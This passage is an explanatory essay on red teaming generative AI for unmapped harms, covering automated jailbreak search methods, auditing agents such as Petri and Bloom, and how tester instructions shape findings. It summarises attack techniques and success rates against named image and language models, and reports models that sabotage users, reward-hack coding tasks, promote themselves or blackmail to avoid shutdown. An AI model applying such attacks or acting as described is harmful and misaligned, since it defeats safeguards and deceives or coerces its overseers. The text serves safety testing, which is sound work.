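# Red teaming generative AI when the possible harms have not been mapped

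## What red teaming is and when a harm counts as unmapped

Red teaming is probing a system, as an adversary or a curious user might, to find harmful behaviour. With generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures or other media on request, it consists mostly of writing inputs and examining the outputs closely. Developers do it before they release a model, and outside researchers, contractors and sometimes the general public do it too. Most exercises start from a list of harms to look for, such as hate speech, sexual content or help with weapons. The search is harder when nobody has a full list. A tester may then provoke a harmful output, and the person scoring it may mark it as acceptable because it fits no category on the score sheet.

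### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Other histories start in the Cold War, when a "red team" in American simulations played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, and AI companies began applying it to language models around 2022. A year later, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried to get large language models to produce harmful content (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*).

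The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines a red team as a group that imitates an adversary's attack on an organisation, but testers of generative AI also imitate people who mean no harm. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) treat ordinary users who come across harmful content by accident as a proper subject for red teaming. They think such an accident is probably worse than an attacker extracting the same content on purpose.

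Red teaming has no settled definition. NIST's entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* calls it a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, which could describe almost any test. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, added "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" to what a red team should find. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this wording left much open, including which behaviours red teaming can realistically catch and who should take part.

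### What happens in a session

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail one of the early large exercises, run by Anthropic with 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Before each conversation, the tester wrote a short note on how they planned to attack. They then chatted with an assistant without knowing which of several models they were using. After each message they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At the end the tester rated their own success from 0 to 4 and moved on to another topic.

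The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they thought the concept too complex and subjective, and let the testers decide what counted. As a side effect, testers could object to something nobody had thought of.

A program can do each of these steps. At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into classes) to label each reply as offensive or not. Half a million questions yielded 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. This was far more than the roughly 39,000 attempts by Anthropic's crowdworkers, but the classifier could detect only offensive replies, whereas the crowdworkers could object to anything.

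The working vocabulary is the same for both kinds of exercise:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | A named class of harmful output, with some rule for telling what falls in it | "Graphic violence", where any visible open wound counts |
| Taxonomy | An organised list of harm categories, often in tiers | "Violence", split into threats, gore and weapons instructions |
| Policy | A developer's written rules on what a system may produce or what users may do with it | A ban on sexual images of real people |
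| Violation | An output that the judge finds to break a stated rule or to fall in a listed harm category | A nude picture of a named actress, under that ban |
| Judge | The person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output is a violation | DeepMind's offensiveness classifier |
| Coverage | How much of the space of possible inputs and harms an exercise has tried | Ten thousand English prompts about violence leave Hindi, and fraud, untouched |
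| Image-conditioned system | A generative system whose output depends on a picture the user supplies, usually together with text | A chatbot that answers questions about an uploaded photograph |

### Three cases

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, compare the usual kind of red teaming to finding a needle in a haystack. The team knows exactly what it wants and only has to search. In reality, they argue, it is more often "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles." A team can be ignorant of which inputs cause trouble, and it can also be ignorant of what the trouble looks like. Keeping those apart gives three cases:

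1. The plan lists the harm category, but nobody knows which inputs trigger it.
2. The plan does not list the category, but a person who saw the output would recognise the harm on sight.
3. The plan does not list the category, and a single output does not show the harm. It appears only over a conversation, across many users or outputs, or to someone with particular knowledge.

An unmapped harm is one that no category in the test plan covers when testing begins, so only cases 2 and 3 involve one.

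DeepMind's chatbot is an example of case 1. The testers were looking for offensive language from the start, but they didn't expect what triggered it. When Perez and colleagues trained the question-writing model to provoke as many offensive replies as possible, it succeeded over 40% of the time, and 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what you would do if you were invisible. Such a question is an implicitly adversarial prompt, meaning one that reads as harmless but leads the system to produce a harmful output. Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest, later collected prompts of this kind for image generators. More or cleverer testing helps in this case because the judge already has a defined harm to check for.

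An example of case 2 comes from comparing Anthropic's exercise with the testing of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in the same year. OpenAI chose specialists from different fields to test DALL·E 2, and their categories included copyright and trademarks, which Ganguli and colleagues say their own exercise neither uncovered nor considered. A human judge who is free to object will probably notice the problem with a famous cartoon character on a beer label, even without legal training, but a classifier trained on offensive language will not.

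Case 3 is harder because a single output may not reveal the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. Any harm would be in the proportions across many images, not in one picture of a woman taking notes for a man, so the team generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the genders by hand. Testers may also lack the expertise to recognise a harm. The same team found language-model judges less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and called in specialists to assess outputs it could not evaluate.

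Whether a harm is unmapped therefore depends on the testers' plan. One team had a category for copyright in 2022, and another did not. Adding a category for "other harmful content" changes little, because it comes with no rule for deciding what belongs in it. Very broad headings have the same weakness. A harm is unmapped if a judge applying the rule as written would not flag the output, even when the harm seems to fit under a heading.

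Real examples don't always fit neatly into one case. Many taxonomies list bias, so the gender bias in the secretary pictures should fall under case 1. But a judge who sees one image at a time will pass every one of them. Until someone judges the images in batches, the team can't detect a harm that its plan lists, and in practice it is no better off than in case 3.

Harms in conversations with a distressed user are harder to classify. Microsoft's testers played people who were grieving, looking for mental health advice or talking of self-harm. A reply that recommends a method of self-harm clearly belongs to a familiar category. A long run of kind replies that together keep someone from seeking help does not, and neither does steady flattery of the sort that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Bullwinkel and colleagues were still working out, with experts in psychology,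 sociology and medicine, how to tell acceptable behaviour from risky behaviour in these conversations. Once a team has that guidance and a judge who reads whole conversations, a case 3 harm becomes a case 1 harm, because the cases describe what the team knows. This can happen in the middle of an exercise.

DeepMind's chatbot sometimes gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own contact details. Perez and colleagues looked for this, but if their plan had covered only offensive language, a reader would have seen a polite reply with a number in it and would have needed a web search to learn that the number was a hospital's. The harm would then have been a borderline example of case 3, and giving the judge a search engine would have moved it to case 2.

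### Benchmarks, jailbreaks and penetration tests

Red teaming that leaves room for unmapped harms is exploratory, and people often confuse it with three other activities.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts scored by fixed rules. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, compare running a benchmark to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise note that safety benchmarks measure notions of harm that existed when the dataset was built. Benchmarks do let everyone run the same test and compare models. Red-teaming findings are hard to compare, but they can supply prompts for the next benchmark.

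Jailbreaking means getting past a system's safety measures to obtain output that its guidelines already forbid. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for the attack success rate, which counts an attempt as 1 if the output complies with the adversarial request and 0 if it does not. If a model refuses the request but produces something else troubling, the score is still 0. Testers do use jailbreaks while exploring, but a user can also get a vile answer to an innocent question without breaking any rule.

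In penetration testing, assessors try to "circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", typically under specific constraints, according to NIST's entry *penetration testing*. Microsoft's team did some of this too, and in one video-processing product it found an outdated component that exposed internal resources, which the developers then updated. Flaws like that are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. Harmful outputs are often harder to assess, because the team may not know how often a prompt works, why it works, or whether the next person would call the result harmful. Feffer and colleagues note that security people draw a similar line within their own field, where red teaming maps the space of vulnerabilities from a threat's point of view and penetration testing actively tries to find them in a given system.

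*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that calling all AI testing "red-teaming" is misleading, and that a legal requirement to red-team would be wide open to interpretation without a shared definition. A company could presumably satisfy such a requirement by running a benchmark. Majumdar and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the practice has become too narrow. Companies probe a finished model for flaws, whereas the original exercise questioned the assumptions behind a plan, including whether to go ahead with it. Both complaints seem largely right.

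### Why a longer list does not solve it

Even a better taxonomy would leave out harms that nobody has noticed. Lin and colleagues review several taxonomies, from an early one with six broad areas to one with 61 specific harm types under 12 headings. They find that lists of harm types tend to overlap and fall short of being comprehensive, though they credit the 61-type version with covering most risks identified in other work. That is a real achievement, but this coverage is judged only against other lists, which have the same gap.

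One group of researchers took 11 harm categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Gillespie and colleagues observe that early red teams built their own taxonomies, and that the categories closely resemble those of social media moderation, which platforms had learned from user complaints, bad press and chance discovery. Platforms that relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms facing women and minorities. Gillespie and colleagues argue by analogy and report no new data on red teams, but their explanation is plausible because people list what they have seen or suffered. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice also tends to reflect risks that are easy to measure, that matter for regulatory compliance, or that have caused public controversy.

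New abilities then add harms that no list could have recorded. Bullwinkel and colleagues, worried that newer models had become more persuasive, connected one to speech recognition and a synthetic voice and built a working automated scammer. Fraud is an old category, but a rule against text that helps a swindler may not cover a system that carries out the swindle itself, by voice, adjusting to what the victim says. The rules a system needs also depend on where it is used. Verma and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that needs a rule about withholding investment advice, which a general taxonomy is unlikely to include.

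A good taxonomy still turns many unmapped harms into case 1 problems, which testers know how to work on. The danger is that testers will look only for the harms on the list. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and call risk coverage a design decision, because the instructions limit which harms testers can find.

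The large developers have made few written commitments to identify unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42 mention that red teaming may surface new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". The scores predate Anthropic's revision of February 2026 and cover only written commitments, so actual practice may be better. Stelling and colleagues could not safely credit work such as Anthropic's open-ended exercise from 2022, because it might have been a one-off experiment.

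## Automated search when failure has not been defined

A program that searches for harmful outputs needs a score to tell whether each attempt improves on the last, and whoever supplies that score has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. At DeepMind, the score came from a classifier for offensive language, so the model that wrote the test questions learned to provoke offensive language. If nobody has defined the failure, the program has nothing to maximise, and defining it first requires already knowing what the search was meant to discover.

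Casper and colleagues also argue that a team with a dependable classifier for some failure can use it to filter the training data or block bad outputs, so red teaming for that failure adds little. This is slightly overstated, since the team may still want to know which inputs cause the failure and why. Still, automated search is easiest to set up for the failures that a team is already best equipped to stop.

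### Building a judge from the model's own output

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) addresses this problem by building the classifier during the exercise instead of starting with one. The title names the method's three steps.

Exploring means finding out what the model produces. The team samples far more text than anyone could read, and most of it is dull and repetitive. To choose what people will read, a program turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences near one another, and groups the embeddings into clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm. It then draws sentences from every cluster, so the selection includes unusual kinds of sentences that make up very little of the output.

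To establish a measure of failure, people read the collected sentences, decide on a set of labels and apply them. The team then trains five classifiers on the labelled sentences, adding paraphrases so that rare labels have enough examples, and uses the classifiers together as the judge. The team can revise its definition of failure during the reading because the labels are not yet final.

The exploit step uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn more reward, to train a second language model to write prompts for the target model to complete. The reward increases with the judge's confidence that the completion is harmful and with the distance between the embeddings of the prompts in each batch. Without the distance term, the prompt writer could keep earning a high reward by repeating one successful prompt.

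The first experiment was a preliminary test on GPT-2-xl, a small, old model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues sampled 80,000 sentences and used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers, which let them measure the results exactly. The classifier marked under 1% of the sentences as toxic. After training, the prompt generators elicited toxic completions 31% of the time on average. Their prompts dealt with men, women, homosexuality and the police, and were milder than the completions. The search failed without the diversity term, producing strings of "would" and "you" that elicited no toxic completions.

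In the second experiment, the team looked for false statements from a version of GPT-3, and here people did the labelling. The team asked the model for interesting facts, filtered out the sentences that least resembled factual claims, and had contractors sort 20,000 statements into true and false by common knowledge, with two people labelling each one. The team added a third label, "neither", after seeing that some statements fit neither category. "Rainforests are amazing places" is neither true nor false in the relevant sense, and other statements were vague or too obscure for a typical person to check. Of all the statements, 60% counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. About two thirds of the "neither" statements were ones that one labeller called true and the other called false, so the label partly reflects disagreement.

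The judge trained on these labels was not very accurate. On held-out statements it recognised 90% of the true ones, 44% of the false ones and only 19% of the "neither" ones. Casper and colleagues argue that accuracy matters less than whether the score guides the search to useful results. The share of output classed as false rose from 30% in the original sample to 74% under the trained prompts, which had converged on Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia. Almost none of the labelled falsehoods concerned politics, so the team concluded that the judge had generalised. Another possible explanation is that the judge was unreliable on politics and the prompt writer exploited its errors. The 74% comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward, and several of the printed completions are too garbled to be true or false.

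The comparison with classifiers trained on an existing dataset is more convincing. Casper and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on CREAK, a collection of about 11,500 true and false claims, and ran the same search. These classifiers labeled 95% of the resulting completions false, but the completions were toxic and violent fragments that made no claim at all. The classifiers had only two labels, so even text that made no claim had to receive one of them, and the search found such text that was labeled false. Using labels from ChatGPT instead of people led to a similar failure.

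Both experiments belong to case 1, where the plan lists the harm and only the triggers are unknown. The team set out to find toxic text and then false text, and added the label "neither" to fix the judge, not to name a new harm. While labelling, a reader could still notice something unlisted, as in case 2, and turn it into a label for the search to target. Whether this works in practice is still open, since Casper and colleagues did not test the method with users who have no prior notion of failure and left that to future work. Labellers can also notice only what they are shown. In the GPT-3 experiment, every sentence came from one of eight requests for a fact, so the labellers would not have seen a harm that appears only after a more unusual request.

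### Keeping the search varied

Most later work assumes a judge is already available and tries to reduce repetition. A program rewarded for success tends to find one trick and repeat it, as DeepMind's did with the word "invisible".

One solution is to give the search a grid to fill. In *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), a version for language models, one axis holds ten risk categories, such as self-harm or fraud, and the other holds ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells stores the best prompt found so far for that combination. In every round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, has a language model rewrite the prompt to suit that cell, and sends the result to the target model. A judge model compares the reply with the one produced by the cell's current prompt, and the cell keeps whichever prompt produced the more unsafe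 reply. This technique, called quality-diversity search, comes from evolutionary computing. It seeks the highest-scoring prompt for each combination of features, whereas ordinary optimisation seeks a single best prompt overall.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% did so from two models with weaker safeguards. The program discards rewrites that are too similar to their parent prompt. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned this filter off, the success rate rose to 99%, but overlap between the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a measure where identical texts score 1. They also trained one Llama model to refuse the prompts the search had found. The success rate on similar prompts held back from training fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search over the same grid against the retrained model still reached 39%. *RainbowPlus*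 (2025) argues that keeping only one prompt per cell limits variety, which later versions of the method try to fix.

A bigger limitation for unmapped harms is that people choose the grid's categories in advance. Samvelyan and colleagues call the search open-ended, which is true of the wording of prompts but not of the categories. If a prompt meant for the fraud cell produced a reply that was harmful in some unlisted way, the judge might well keep the prompt, because it compares replies for unsafety in general. But the program assigns each prompt to a cell before writing it and does not reclassify it afterwards, so the prompt would still be labelled as fraud. Only one of the paper's two measures of success would count it: GPT-4 judged whether a reply was unsafe in any way, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counted only violations of the cell's own category. The method therefore addresses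 case 1, though a grid might contain an accidental case 2 find, and a person could check by reading all hundred replies in one sitting.

A looser approach is to reward variety directly. Curiosity-driven methods add a bonus for prompts unlike those the program has already tried, without using a grid or categories. But the bonus measures how unusual a prompt is, and an unusual prompt can lead to an ordinary output, so the search still relies on a judge to determine which outputs are worth having. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) ran a curiosity-driven method against an image generator, with an off-the-shelf detector of sexual images as the judge. The method's success rate was 100% according to the detector, but zero according to a stricter judge that the team had checked against human labels. When the stricter judge supplied the reward, the same method reached 13% on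 a lightly moderated system and zero on a heavily moderated one. The curiosity bonus had widened the search, but it was still a case 1 search and depended on the quality of the judge.

People can supply the variety instead. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 implicitly adversarial prompts from the Adversarial Nibbler contest, 250 for each of four kinds of failure (bias, hate, sexual content and violence). They identified seven strategies, including vagueness, negation and a change of place, from the contestants' explanations of how their prompts worked. Four language models then wrote variations on every seed prompt using each strategy, and a clustering step kept the four most dissimilar variations for each seed and strategy. This produced 27,650 prompts, slightly fewer than the planned 28,000 because the models sometimes refused.

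The enlarged set drew unsafe images about as often as the human originals, with rates between 12% and 36% depending on the classifier. It included 535 places, compared with 58 in the originals. This is a real gain in coverage, because a team writing prompts by hand is unlikely to think of 500 places. However, the new prompts still cover only the seeds' four kinds of failure, so the expansion also belongs to case 1. The classifiers also miss some of the problems that people found. For example, Quaye and colleagues fault the pictures produced by the contest prompt "Friday prayers" for showing only Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services. A nudity detector cannot detect this bias, however many places the prompts name. Detecting it requires a judge that looks at the pictures together, as with Microsoft's secretaries.

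Implicitly adversarial prompts can also be the direct target of a search. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, score each attempt by subtracting the harmfulness of the prompt from the harmfulness of the picture:

score = 0.8 × (image harm) − 0.2 × (text harm)

A harmless-looking prompt that leads to a bad picture scores highest. The program learns from earlier rounds which words tend to go with high scores and favours them, with a penalty for repeating the same ones. The formula contains no harm category and could in principle count any kind of bad picture, but its judge assigns every violation to a category from a fixed set. The choice of judge can also greatly change the result. When Ma and colleagues tested one older method against the same image generator, its success rate was 50% with one model as the judge and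 1.3% with a commercial image-safety service. The search looks for surprising inputs but does not change the definition of harm, which remains that of case 1.

RISE itself moves the search up a level. Many attack programs rewrite one prompt at a time, and Kharlapenko and colleagues found that one of them seldom strayed far from its human-written starting points. RISE evolves strategies, meaning written instructions for composing prompts. A language model follows a strategy to write prompts, the image generator makes three pictures for each prompt, and the prompt's score is that of its worst picture:

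s(p) = max(J(x₁), J(x₂), J(x₃))

where J is the judge's score for a picture. A strategy's fitness is the mean score of its three best prompts. Most prompts fail or hit a filter, so a mean over all of them would mainly show how well a strategy avoids the filter, and a rare breakthrough would vanish in the average. Sixteen separate populations of strategies evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members. The program then freezes the best five strategies and uses them to write more attacks.

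In tests for nudity, the frozen strategies succeeded on 13% of prompts against OpenAI's DALL·E 3, 9% against Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3% against OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. People confirmed the hits. Three older methods scored zero on DALL·E 3 when Kharlapenko and colleagues judged them the same way.

RISE has a lot of freedom in how it attacks, but it depends on a definition of failure more than its predecessors did. If the target is vague, the search fills up with harmless borderline pictures that fool the judge. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore wrote strict criteria for each category, ran small pilots, inspected the pictures that had fooled the judge, tightened the wording and then froze it. Much like in Casper and colleagues' establishing step, people improved a definition by looking at outputs, but they weren't looking for a new category. The program also needed a hint about what to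 depict. In a small-scale test, it succeeded 0.2% of the time with only the criterion and 2.9% of the time when people added a few one-sentence scenes. RISE is excellent for case 1, but it would probably work poorly for a harm that people cannot yet describe strictly. It already had trouble with graphic violence and hate because the human labellers agreed less about them than about nudity.

### Goals stated in a sentence

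If an automated search needs a definition of failure, the next best option is to design it to work from a rough one. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues try to train an attack model that accepts any goal described in plain words, including goals that were not in its training. Their reason is that most automated attackers learn from content-safety classifiers, which are good at detecting profanity and sexual content but poor at detecting newer problems, such as a coding assistant that leaks data.

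A team at NVIDIA starts from a one-line goal, such as getting the target model to write malware. A large language model expands the goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for deciding whether a reply has met the goal. A much smaller model then learns to write attacks by reinforcement learning. An attack earns a reward of 1 if a judge model using the rubric finds that it worked, 0 if it failed and −0.2 if it was badly formatted. Because the rubric is generated automatically, nobody has to build a classifier for the goal.

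On goals from the training set, the best version raised the attack success rate from 34% for the untrained model to 85%. The gain was modest on goals it had not seen, where the rate rose from 21% to 29%, and a version trained against a different target reached 38%. The team scored the unseen goals with separate detectors, mostly programs that look for fixed patterns, so the attack model could not have learned to exploit its grader.

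Attack success on some unseen goals stayed at zero because the large model, while expanding the one-line description, had changed the goal so much that the attacks no longer aimed at what the detector checked for. A person who knew what the goal meant would presumably have caught this by reading the expanded version, and Padmakumar and colleagues recommend this check. They also tried adding a bonus for diversity. In some runs, the attacks became more varied and more successful on unseen goals, but other runs collapsed.

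An attack model of this kind still belongs to case 1, since somebody has to state the goal, but it makes moving from case 2 to case 1 much easier. Once testers have noticed an unexpected harm and can describe it in a sentence, they can search for more examples without weeks of labelling. For an exploratory team, that may be more useful than a slightly higher attack success rate.

### Agents that audit a model

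Auditing agents come closest to searching without a predefined list of failures. They are language models that probe a target model in long conversations, inventing users, documents and tools as they go. One widely used example is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic built so that researchers could test many hypotheses about a model with a few minutes' work on each. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, along with a third version of the software that separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each on its own (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

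A Petri run begins with a seed, a paragraph that describes a situation. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor model uses the seed to invent a user, write the target's standing instructions and conduct the conversation. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on a range of dimensions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which used Petri to measure misbehaviour in models that had learned to cheat, reports that the standard package has 173 seeds and 38 dimensions. Most dimensions name a particular behaviour, such as unprompted flattery, and some, such as how funny the model is, have little to do with harm. One dimension, "concerning", covers anything the target does that is "concretely concerning or dangerous".

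The seeds limit Petri to situations that somebody has thought of. One built-in seed, for example, deals with the known problem of flattery during a manic episode. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri as a tool for testing hypotheses that researchers specify, which is how many people use it. But the judge scores each transcript on many dimensions, so a conversation set up to test one behaviour can reveal another. While running a varied set of seeds, Anthropic noticed models trying to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It then made whistleblowing the subject of a case study. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new seeds, which should make such unplanned findings more likely.

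Bloom, another Anthropic tool, starts from a single behaviour that a researcher describes. It generates many scenarios around that behaviour, runs them and reports how often the behaviour appears. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) recommend using Petri first to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how widespread it is. To test these measurements, they gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom's results distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. Their preferred judge model also ranked 40 transcripts much as human readers did, with a correlation of 0.86, although they had refined its instructions by studying its earlier mistakes.

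Bloom is designed for case 1. Petri also fits case 1 when it is given a specific seed and a specific dimension. With varied seeds and the "concerning" dimension, Petri addresses case 2 and, because its judge reads whole conversations, the part of case 3 where no single reply shows the harm.

### Whether a judge can flag what nobody listed

An automated search with a narrow judge cannot find a category of failure that the judge was not built to detect. Suppose a chatbot reproduces a copyrighted story in reply to a polite request. An offensiveness classifier scores the reply near zero, so the search learns to avoid such requests and tries them less often than random prompting would.

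Someone can ask a general language model whether anything is wrong with an output and get a sensible answer without supplying a list of possible failures, because its training text covers copyright, hospital phone numbers and much else. A few experiments now provide evidence on how well this works.

Before Petri, Anthropic built an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel and rated them for worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that this agent uncovered seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agents had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as a slight tendency towards self-promotion, and with behaviours that were hard to provoke, such as cheating on programming tests. Only the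 subtle ones are a problem with the judge, because no judge can recognise a behaviour that the auditor failed to provoke. Gupta and colleagues saw how much the auditor matters when they had different models conduct the same scenarios. For one planted trait, the gap between the altered model and the ordinary one was about six points out of ten with most auditors and one point with GPT-5.

Self-promotion was the only one of the ten behaviours for which Bloom found no difference between the altered model and the ordinary one. The automated score was correct, but Gupta and colleagues had to read the transcripts to discover why. The ordinary model, which was supposed to be clean, promoted itself just as much as the one in which they had planted the fault.

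Human review also improved detection in a rehearsal for the audits Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The test included three models built to sabotage their users' work. The automated auditor's scores and written report exposed only one of them. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The general judge had therefore ranked the right conversations near the top without identifying the sabotage in them. A vague score like "concerning" may be more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for reaching a verdict.

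A vague score has its own problems. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concedes that Petri's judges often use the same underlying models it tests, and may penalise ambiguous replies too heavily or favour certain styles. If the target and the judge share a blind spot, the search will miss it no matter how long it runs.

The newest test of Petri suggests that auditors also benefit greatly from a description of the harm. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had auditors look for reward hacking, in which a coding agent uses an illegitimate workaround on an impossible task. When they gave the auditors records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose for every pair of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of this increase came from the benchmark's abstract, a paragraph explaining the behaviour and how the benchmark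 provokes it. Auditors given only the abstract did nearly as well as those given the full records. The effect did not carry over to a different version of the same task, so this evidence is limited. But if a single paragraph can help this much, auditors are at a serious disadvantage when the harm is one that nobody could describe in advance.

A further weakness of all the controlled tests is that researchers devised the behaviours to be found. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditing agents to find. It will make agents much easier to compare, but researchers also thought of, described and trained in every one of its behaviours. The agent starts without the description, as case 2 requires, yet success shows only that it can find the kind of thing researchers imagine. The evidence for behaviours that nobody had imagined is anecdotal. It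 includes the whistleblowing and the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic's earlier agent helped to find in Claude 4, a drift into effusive spiritual talk in long conversations. This state is not obviously a harm, which makes it a good example of an output that nobody would have put on a list. Petri's dimensions now include one for spiritual behaviour that the user did not prompt.

These results refute the strong form of the claim, because a general judge has picked out behaviour that its instructions did not name. A weaker form survives, which is that the judge will miss behaviour that its training did not lead it to flag as odd, and that a person often has to explain what the odd behaviour means. New kinds of misbehaviour that test this keep appearing. A year after reporting that models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment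 in Summer 2026*, described four more failures in frontier models, including mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

General judges are less useful so far for the rest of case 3. A model that reads one transcript at a time cannot detect a bias that appears only across hundreds of them, whatever its instructions. Bloom takes a first step towards solving this with a second judge, which receives the scores and summaries of a whole batch and writes a report on them. In one test, it described an ordinary Claude model as somewhat prone to inappropriate emotional bonding, and the altered version as doing so systematically with vulnerable users. Researchers had specified this behaviour beforehand, but the design would also let a team give such a judge a mixed batch and ask what looks strange. A larger batch would not supply the knowledge needed to identify harms that only a specialist would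 recognise.

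## How instructions steer human and automated testers

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise usually give human testers a page or so of instructions, and they give an auditing agent such as Petri a seed. Testers who are told only to make the system misbehave may find something nobody expected, but many will try harms that are familiar or easy to provoke. If the organisers assign each tester a specific harm, they can spread the effort evenly over their list, but the testers then have little reason to look for anything else.

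The models in Anthropic's 2022 red teaming exercise were trained partly on Python code, so they might well have helped someone write malicious software, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that tried this. They could have told testers that such requests counted as attacks, but they kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity. They acknowledged that they did not know how to balance specific instructions with creative freedom.

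### Testers with a free hand

Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly and "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They offered a short list of sample topics and told testers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. They also encouraged testers to choose topics within their own tolerance instead of assigning disturbing ones. This was considerate, and testers reported enjoying the work, but it meant that nobody had to cover the subjects most people would rather avoid. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking and terrorism were among the rarer topics in the data.

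The team turned each transcript into an embedding and plotted the embeddings on a map to see what the attacks had targeted. Some groups were predictable, such as requests for discriminatory remarks or for advice on committing violence. Another group of 916 attacks tried to extract personal information. Two small groups were more surprising. One consisted of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation, and the other of conversations about animal cruelty.

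Reviewers then labelled a random sample of 1,000 transcripts with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Most of these are probably what people would think of first if asked to make a chatbot offensive. The label "Other" was also common, even though the team had drawn up the 20 topics partly by reading the 100 most harmful conversations. The open instructions had therefore led testers to produce material that did not fit the list. It is unclear how much of this was a new kind of harm, since an odd but harmless request would also be labelled "Other".

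The search was narrower than the total of 38,961 attacks suggests. About 50 of the 324 testers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some testers also reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff successfully attacked the model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset.

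Open instructions also make the results harder to judge. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of each of the 1,000 sampled attacks, and compared their ratings with the tester's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement among the reviewers and the tester was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester who had written the attack. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the team had deliberately not defined harm.

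### Instructions built from parameters

Researchers at Google tried the opposite approach. In the exercise that Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe, a program wrote separate instructions for every conversation by filling in a template. It chose values at random for up to five parameters:

1. The rule to break, taken from the developer's content policy.
2. How adversarial to be (low, medium or high).
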